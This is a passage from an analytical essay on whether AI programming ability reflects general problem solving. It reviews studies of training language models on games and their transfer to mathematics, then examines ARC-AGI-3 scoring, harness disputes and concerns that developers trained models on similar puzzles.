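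A defender of the problem-solving view can accept most of this and reply that acquiring and applying knowledge is itself problem solving. Finding out how a country taxes a cross-border sale means deciding whom to ask, noticing when two answers conflict and working out which applies. Combining the two ideas is not new. Stefik and Martin (1977) wrote in *A Review of Knowledge Based Problem Solving* that people in their field generally accepted that a problem-solving system needs a lot of specific knowledge to work well in a complex domain. *Expertise in Problem Solving* describes researchers in psychology and AI increasingly emphasizing the structure of knowledge when they explain intelligence. "Mainly problem solving" and "mainly knowledge" might then be two descriptions of the same work.

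That reply is right that acquiring knowledge on the job is problem solving, but not every application of knowledge is. A programmer building her sixth invoicing system who stores money in exact decimal form is using a method she already has. Someone who has never met the issue, and who traces a stray cent back to the way computers store fractions, is solving a problem. Both may write the same line of code, so telling the two cases apart requires finding out what each programmer already knew.

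The two views also lead to different predictions. Suppose a tax specialist needs 10 days to write an invoice program and an equally able newcomer needs 30. If a full written account of the tax rules cuts the newcomer's time to 12 days, missing facts explain most of the gap. If the newcomer still needs 28 days, the specialist's advantage must lie mostly in something harder to pass on, perhaps a theory in Naur's sense. Jackson's two requests for the same program were a crude experiment of this kind.

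A language model gets most of its knowledge during training. When someone asks it for an invoice program, it may already know the relevant rules and many similar programs, and so have little left to find out. The finished program could then be much weaker evidence of problem solving than the same program written by a person who started from nothing.

### What the knowledge view predicts

If programming is mostly knowledge, a system trained on most of the world's public code, along with the manuals and discussions about it, could excel at programming without excelling at general problem solving. On this view, we should expect fast progress in programming, but that progress would be only weak evidence about other abilities. Machines might improve just as quickly in other fields where most of the knowledge is written down.

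The knowledge view also predicts that models will be best at common kinds of program in well-documented subjects, and will get worse as the subject becomes more obscure, even when the reasoning is no harder. If programming is mainly problem solving, the difficulty of the reasoning should matter more than the obscurity of the subject.

The forecast of fast progress does not apply to knowledge that nobody wrote down. A company's order database might have two fields for the customer's country because of a merger that only one retired employee remembers. A model could not learn which field to use for tax from any amount of public code. Private code is a smaller obstacle, because a model can read it once the company grants access, though the model may still not know why the code was written that way.

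A coding agent can discover some of this itself by running the old program on past orders, comparing the results with the invoices customers accepted, and asking staff about the differences. If it did this well in a company unlike any in its training, that would be much better evidence of general problem solving than writing another standard program, because it couldn't just recall the answer.

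## Whether training on games improves reasoning elsewhere

If getting better at games makes a machine better at reasoning, a language model that practises only games should also improve at mathematics and programming. Researchers could not test this with AlphaZero, which can only play games, but they can train a language model on tic-tac-toe and then test it on mathematics. Several teams have run experiments like this since 2025, using small models and mostly very simple games. Scores rose on some tests unrelated to the games, but it is often unclear whether the models learned to reason better or only to use abilities they already had.

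### How the experiments work

Each team took a language model already trained on text and tested it on tasks outside the games. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on games alone, using rewards from the game, and repeated the tests.

As with chess lessons for children, a higher score after training on games means little without a comparison, such as a copy of the model trained on mathematics or rewarded at random. Almost any further training might teach a model to finish its answers in time and write them in the form the test requires. The starting point also matters, because a base model has only learned to predict text and may lose marks by rambling, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to do what people ask.

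Rewards need some care when a model plays against itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple trading game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore kept a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and credited the model with the difference between its result R and that average:

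b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

credit = R − b

If first players have averaged 0.40, a win raises the average to 0.43 and receives a credit of 0.57, while a loss lowers it to 0.33 and receives −1.33. When the researchers left out this correction, the model stopped writing any reasoning before its moves and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent, so training on games can evidently harm reasoning elsewhere as well as improve it.

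### From box puzzles to mathematics

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) shows how gains from training on a game can fade as the test becomes less like the game. The researchers trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, on simplified versions of two games. One copy learned Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target, on a six-by-six board. Another learned Tetris on a four-by-four board, with two kinds of block and no rotation. The table gives success rates in per cent.

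| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Block stacking, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Block stacking, written as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Block stacking, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
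| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The block-stacking results are the most informative because all three versions posed the same planning problem in different notations. Sokoban training helped a lot when the blocks appeared as a list or a grid, but not at all when they were described in sentences. So the model probably improved more at reading layouts, which Sokoban requires, than at planning. The school mathematics test is less informative because a model that already scores 89.5 per cent has little room to improve. The database test, the closest thing here to programming, left plenty of room, but both copies got worse at it.

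*SPIRAL* found much larger gains in mathematics. Its main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 34.0 per cent on eight tests before training and 44.5 after learning all three games. Six of the tests cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science, and one covers many academic subjects. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, tic-tac-toe alone to 41.3 and the trading game alone to 40.0. Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random starts, and the results varied by only about half a point. When they instead trained the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, it reached 39.7, so playing the games helped more than imitating good play.

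Surprisingly, training on a three-card poker game helped with olympiad problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games taught general habits, such as working through cases one at a time. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for these habits in the trained model's written reasoning. By the end of training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the poker games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. These figures don't show that the habit came from poker, because a model trained on text has already seen many mathematical solutions that work through cases. Calculating expected values, which poker rewards directly, appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions.

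Another result from the same work suggests that getting better at a game does not necessarily improve reasoning. One copy of the model practised against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, instead of against itself. Its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but the copy trained this way on Kuhn poker averaged 33.4 on the eight tests, slightly less than before training. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, whereas self-play kept presenting new ones. If so, whether reasoning improves depends on how a model practises.

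### Games with pictures

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on two tasks. In Snake, the model received a position on a 10-by-10 board and output the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it received two views of an object and classified the rotation between them as 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers generated 36,000 examples of each task.

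| Test | Before training | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

The largest gains came on tests that involve space and shape. Training on Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, and training on Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. This again suggests that transfer depends on what the game and the test have in common.

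The gain in mathematics was smaller, and part of it may have come from hints in the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o write these hints, which included advice to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distance, the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Calculating distances gives the model some mathematics practice while it plays Snake. When the model was trained on Snake alone, its mathematics score rose from 47.7 to 49.4 with hints and only to 48.0 without them.

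Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent on one of the two geometry tests, where the original Qwen model had scored 45.6. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at geometry, so the low score more likely came from the way it wrote its answers. On mathematics with pictures, the two models scored almost the same, at 50.6 and 50.1.

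### Game training against mathematics and code training

Comparing models from different laboratories leaves too many differences uncontrolled. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by training three copies of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the same method. One copy trained on 100 games, another on 100 difficult mathematics problems, and the third on 100 programming problems, where it earned a reward only if its program passed every test.

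The games included puzzles, mazes, dungeon exploration and simplified arcade games. The model saw each game as a grid of text symbols with a key, and replied with a named action such as moving right. Each update used 1,024 attempts, in groups of 32 attempts at the same task, and game training lasted 100 updates. The method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

credit = score − average score of the group

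If eight of the 32 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all 32 get the same score, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Training on the games raised the average score on new instances of the same 100 games from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then gave all the models 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. Each model had three attempts at each problem and could write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

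| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0 |
| Programming problems | 59.0 |
| Mathematics problems | 62.3 |
| Games | 63.5 |

This is the best evidence so far that practice at games can help with other kinds of problem. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, game training raised the score on the 23 kinds of problem that are not games from 48.5 to 58.1 per cent. The algebra score rose from 64.7 to 77.1 per cent.

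The lead over mathematics training is much less secure. It was 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 2.0, and it depended on how many tokens the models could write. Mathematics training was ahead at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the difference at 16,000 could be chance. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, mathematics training was slightly ahead even at the highest limit, by 74.7 to 74.2 per cent, though that difference could also be chance.

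The comparison may also have favored games. A game can generate new situations indefinitely, but the other copies had only 100 fixed problems each. If they trained for as many updates as the game copy, they saw each problem about 32 times and made 32 attempts each time. Once a model gets all 32 attempts at a problem right, it learns nothing more from that problem. The mathematics copy improved quickly and then leveled off, as it would if it had learned all it could from its problems. Training on a thousand varied mathematics problems might have produced a different ranking.

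Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the test problems but not how much the result would vary if they trained the models again. All three copies also used the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update changes a model, and a rate that suits games may not suit mathematics or code. In a separate experiment on the game Snake, raising the rate fivefold improved the final score on the easy version from 0.59 to 0.90, but doubling that higher rate made learning collapse.

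The benefits did not clearly extend to harder mathematics or software work. The researchers compared the original model and the game-trained copy on recent mathematics competitions, collected in MathArena, and on SWE-bench, where a coding agent has to fix faults in real software projects.

| Test | Before (%) | After games (%) | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, 2,000 tokens | 21.2 | 23.4 | +2.2 (1.5 to 2.9) |
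| Reasoning Gym, 8,000 tokens | 44.1 | 53.3 | +9.2 (8.4 to 10.1) |
| Reasoning Gym, 16,000 tokens | 54.2 | 62.6 | +8.4 (7.4 to 9.3) |
| MathArena | 78.6 | 78.4 | −0.1 (−2.5 to 2.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.6 | 7.2 | −2.4 (−4.8 to 0.0) |
| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 (−1.6 to 3.3) |

The last two rows matter most for the claim about programming. Training on a hundred games that covered planning, exploration and memory produced no clear improvement at repairing software. We can't tell why from this result. Repairing software may depend on knowledge that games don't supply, as the knowledge view holds, or a model this small may fail at nearly all of these repair tasks for other reasons.

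*SPIRAL* includes a similar comparison with mathematics. Training the same base model on a standard set of about 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average score to 46.0, compared with 44.5 for games. Adding games after the mathematics raised it to 47.9. Three very simple games therefore did almost as well as thousands of mathematics problems, even though most of the tests were in mathematics. It seems more likely that both kinds of practice brought out much the same ability, which the model had already acquired from text, than that the games taught it a great deal of mathematical reasoning.

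### Whether the ability was already there

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. It reported that even random rewards raised mathematics scores in some models, notably ones from the Qwen family. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have made the models more often use what they already knew. All four studies of game training relied mainly or entirely on Qwen models.

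Xie and colleagues checked for this effect by training a copy of their model on Snake with random moves marked as correct. That copy averaged 49.4 across mathematics, geometry and block scenes, close to the original model's 49.1, while the copy trained with correct labels averaged 62.3. In *SPIRAL*, performance collapsed when the model practised against an opponent that moved at random. So the simplest version of the rival explanation, that any training would produce the gains, is wrong for these experiments.

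A subtler version of the explanation is still possible. If a model can reason carefully but often doesn't, and careful reasoning wins more games, then training on games will make it reason carefully more often. Its mathematics scores will then rise even though it has learned no new way to solve a problem. This effect requires a meaningful reward, so it is consistent with the results with random labels.

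The pattern of gains across starting models in *SPIRAL* supports this version. The scores are averages over the eight tests.

| Starting model | Further training before the games? | Before games | After games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | No | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes, to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
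| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes, to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Yes, to follow instructions | 74.1 | 75.9 |

The base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the models with further training gained two points or less. The Llama model, which had further training, started with the lowest score of all, so a lack of room to improve can't fully explain the difference. Ordinary further training apparently teaches much of what the base models learned from the games. This may also explain why *SPIRAL* found so much more transfer to mathematics than *lmgame-Bench*, which started with an instruction-tuned model.

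At the start of training, games between two copies of the base model lasted 1.7 moves on average. By the end, they lasted 9.6. Nobody can win tic-tac-toe in fewer than five moves, so many of the early games presumably ended because the model failed to give a legal move. Liu and colleagues also had several models play six different games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. The base model won 18.7 per cent of the time and the game-trained model won 59.5 per cent, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version won 57.6 per cent without any of this game training.

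*lmgame-Bench* reports a similar result for online shopping. Sokoban training raised the model's success rate from 7.0 to 19.1 per cent when it had to write out its thoughts before acting. But the untrained model succeeded 37.9 per cent of the time when it could act without writing them, so it already had the ability to shop, and the required format had been lowering its score.

The most likely hidden factor in *GlyphBench* is answer length. The original model reached the 32,000-token limit in 22.6 per cent of its attempts, and the game-trained copy in only 6.5 per cent. The average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Since most unfinished answers count as wrong, finishing more of them could account for much or even all of the 7.4-point gain. It would also explain why there was no change on MathArena, where the models could write twice as much. Creus Castanyer and colleagues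 point out that training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this can't by itself explain why training on games worked better. Reaching an answer with less writing is a real improvement, and perhaps a sign of better-organised reasoning, but it is less than we would expect from the argument from skill.

### What would settle it

A convincing experiment would start with a capable model that already follows instructions and finishes its answers, so that training on games couldn't raise its scores just by teaching it to do those things. The prompts would contain no mathematical hints. The researchers would train some copies of the model on games, others on equally varied mathematics and programming problems, and others on the same games with random rewards. They would tune the learning rate for each kind of training and repeat every run several times.

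The outside tests should include work that looks nothing like a game, such as repairing software. The original model in *GlyphBench* fixed 48 of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, and the game-trained copy fixed 36. If five separately trained copies had each fixed about 75, while the copies with random rewards stayed near 48, that would be strong evidence of far transfer. The evidence would be stronger still if the original model had failed to fix many of the additional faults even once in hundreds of attempts, because the training would then be very unlikely to have only made existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues applied the same kind of check to training with verifiable rewards.

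The experiment would also need larger models. None of the models trained in these four studies had more than about eight billion parameters, and none became exceptional at a game as demanding as chess or Go. A larger model might learn more general lessons because it can play more complicated games. But the most capable models have already been trained heavily in following instructions and reasoning, and in *SPIRAL* the models with that kind of training gained the least.

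## What the ARC-AGI tests measure and what the scores show

Another way to look for general problem solving is to give a machine a game it has never practised and measure how quickly it learns to win, as the latest ARC-AGI test does. The idea behind the series comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for a system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the practice it has had) and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

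Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a designer can produce any amount of it by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. A program that stored the best move for every Go position in a table would play perfectly without working anything out, and it would be useless on a board with an extra row. AlphaGo Zero did learn, and it plays well in positions it has never met, but after millions of practice games little about the task was new to it, so its victories are almost no evidence of intelligence in this sense.

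*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but treats that efficiency as one sign of intelligence. The weaker claim is enough here because general problem solving, as defined in section one, also means coping without a prepared method.

### From grids to games

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second grid every black patch enclosed by green has turned yellow.

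Solving this takes no schooling, only understanding what it means for one thing to be inside another. Chollet calls such basic ideas core knowledge, which also includes the persistence of objects, simple geometry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. ARC Prize limits its tests to these ideas because success that depended on specialised knowledge might reflect how cleverly the developer supplied it.

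ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules combine several steps. The average task takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the earlier test.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or what counts as winning. A language model gets a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each game's first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

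In the first level of a game labelled ar25, the player has to discover that movement is mirrored. *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, besthub.dev's secondary account of early attempts, reports that Claude Opus found this rule but then imagined another in the second level, involving "drilling", that did not exist. The game has only a code for a name because a descriptive title would give the player a hint.

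The designers also tried to make each game new. They avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key. If one short program could solve two games, they considered the games too similar. They also tested levels with random play. They generally wanted a random player to win less than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed tutorial levels to be easier. A random player beats the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

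Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means the foundation uses them to test commercial models but doesn't publish them. The remaining 55 are for a competition.

### How a game is scored

A level's score depends on the human baseline h and the number of actions the machine took, a:

level score = (h ÷ a)², with h ÷ a capped at 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. In official runs, the foundation saves money by stopping a machine after five times the human median number of actions, so a completed level normally scores at least about 4 per cent. Only actions in the game count, and there is no limit on how long the machine can compute between them.

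The baseline for each game comes from ten members of the public playing it for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished by how few actions they took and uses the upper median action count, which is the third-place player's if four or five people finished. This rule dates from an April 2026 revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original March version, which used the second-best of the ten players and capped the ratio at 1, so a machine gained nothing by beating the baseline.

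Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. An invented example shows how the parts combine:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Contribution to the game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 8 | 132% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 17.1 |
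| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The game score is 44.2 per cent. On level 1 the ratio is 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1.15 before squaring. The April revision also limits the game score to the combined weight of the completed levels, which is 10/15 (66.7 per cent) here, so very efficient play on early levels can't make up for failing the last one. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), so real games are usually longer than this example.

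The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten players completed every level of each game. It doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent. People who fail a level don't affect its baseline, and slower players lose credit quickly because of the squaring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rule makes one plausible. A machine that scores 100 per cent is therefore doing about as well as a good newcomer, and probably much better than the average person.

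In its earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and machines learn. It does so only partly, because it counts practice within the game but not what the machine learned beforehand, and Chollet's definition requires both. Keeping the games secret addresses this indirectly. The score also leaves out the cost of thinking. Paying people to play 55 games would cost roughly $1,000 at the foundation's rates for testers, while GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817.

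### From under 1 per cent to 100

In the summer of 2025, before the full test came out, the foundation held a small competition with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and mostly explored to try to find a winning sequence. This was far from understanding the games, but the best general language model scored only 0.50 per cent on the full test in March 2026.

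The following scores are for the semi-private games. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also appear in Alberto's commentary in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

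Squaring makes some of these jumps look larger than the change in play. A machine that finishes every level scores 25 per cent if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and 64 per cent if it takes a quarter more. But the models were also finishing games that earlier models had not. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

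The records of play also show a change in how models worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to besthub.dev, Opus 4.7 tended to settle too confidently on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 produced many theories, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble acting on them. Opus 5 translated games into algebra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

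In Newell and Simon's terms, Astra was building its own problem space, which people had to do for the General Problem Solver. Astra also had to infer the goal, whereas even MuZero received a score. Astra's result is therefore closer to general problem solving than anything the game champions did.

Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. In the run that produced that figure, it averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level than the baseline, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

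Other companies soon caught up. In ARC Prize's list of results up to 20 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100.00. The list has only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, so comparing these scores with Astra's 62.7 requires knowing which harness produced them.

Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Either skill at inferring rules from finished examples does little to help a model discover rules by acting, or much of the ARC-AGI-2 score comes from familiarity with that kind of puzzle.

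### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores come from running the same model on the same games in two different setups. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

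OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting gave the model any information about the games. OpenAI's argument is good, because nobody would measure how fast people learn a game by erasing their thoughts after each move.

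The Decoder reported that the new figure beat Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the two models had played different games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the public games are easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also describes them as easier, but the testing policy that ARC Prize had in force in November describes them as harder.

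ARC Prize had kept its harness minimal because it feared that engineers could build much of the intelligence into the harness. People can walk into its testing centre and solve a new game without special software, and Chollet thinks a generally intelligent machine should also manage without task-specific help.

A harness built at Duke University let a model write Python code to search its own record of the game. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87, up from 0.0 per cent without it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. The Decoder describes these results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

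However, the researchers who built the harnesses worked from three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), which did not include tr87. The result may therefore show that the harness suited some new games and not others. That would still be a good reason to distrust a score from a few games, but it would be weaker evidence that engineers had built in the answers.

The foundation also concluded from the 97.1 per cent score that models could read the grids well enough, since the same model had scored zero without help. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, determines the score. People see a picture, while a language model usually receives a long block of symbols. If the paper is right, some of the early failures came more from trouble seeing the game than from trouble reasoning about it.

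Chollet's reply to OpenAI was fairly friendly. According to The Decoder, he welcomed the company's progress on how best to test its models. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clear. ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately. Its results for Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest $100, were:

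| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Standard harness, higher reasoning effort raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model finished in fewer actions. Reasoning effort made hardly any difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That run would have had little hidden reasoning to retain, so the benefit presumably came mostly from a better record of the game. ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of a point or so between the adapter scores mean little.

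The right score to use depends on the comparison. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison between the models is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8. But 99.9 seems the better figure for judging whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The adapter supplies memory and no knowledge of the games, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. Using that figure does mean comparing a person with a model together with its memory software.

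### Whether the models trained for the test

The more serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar to the models. ARC Prize itself suspects that developers trained models on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", using the numbers that ARC tasks assign to those colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the numbering.

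Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. Eventually most of the secret puzzles will resemble something the model has practised. Developers can do the same with games that have a clear win, and ARC-AGI-3's format has been public since its launch. ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, but practice on similar games could raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

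The best outside check on an ARC-AGI-3 score is for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private test made up of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5 to 30.2 per cent.

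In one of the Witness games, built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from experience of other games. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought the results were consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though he could not tell from his test what data Anthropic had used.

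Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one poor result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller.

Some of the difference could also come from the scoring. Halving the number of actions on a level can quadruple its ARC-AGI-3 score, so the sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable unless Witness scores games the same way. Still, we'd expect a large gain on the famous test and a modest one on the private test if Opus 5 had become better at reasoning and had also practised this type of puzzle. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

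Astra's results are a weaker sign of the same thing. TNW reports that Astra scored 67 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Opus 5 got the same score, although Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 may be specific to games, or programming may depend more on knowledge that both models already had.

If developers did train models on thousands of similar games, success on a new one is closer to near transfer. That transfer would still be much broader than AlphaZero's, since one trained model would handle games whose rules and goals it had to discover.

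### What a human-level score establishes

A machine that scores near 100 per cent can work out an unfamiliar game of this kind and win it in about as few actions as a good human newcomer. Memorising particular games can't explain such a score if the semi-private games have stayed secret. Togelius and his colleagues wrote that language models would almost certainly fail at a game the models had not seen. That no longer holds for small, turn-based puzzle games, though their own test uses commercial games, which are far longer and more varied.

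Astra therefore learned as fast as a human on ARC-AGI-3, if we count only the actions it took within each game and let it use software to preserve its memory. It is much less clear whether Astra learned as efficiently in Chollet's full sense, because its training gave it far more experience than any human tester could have had.

In a statement that OpenAI published with the launch, ARC Prize's Kamradt called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and "a meaningful step change". But the foundation declined to call it an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

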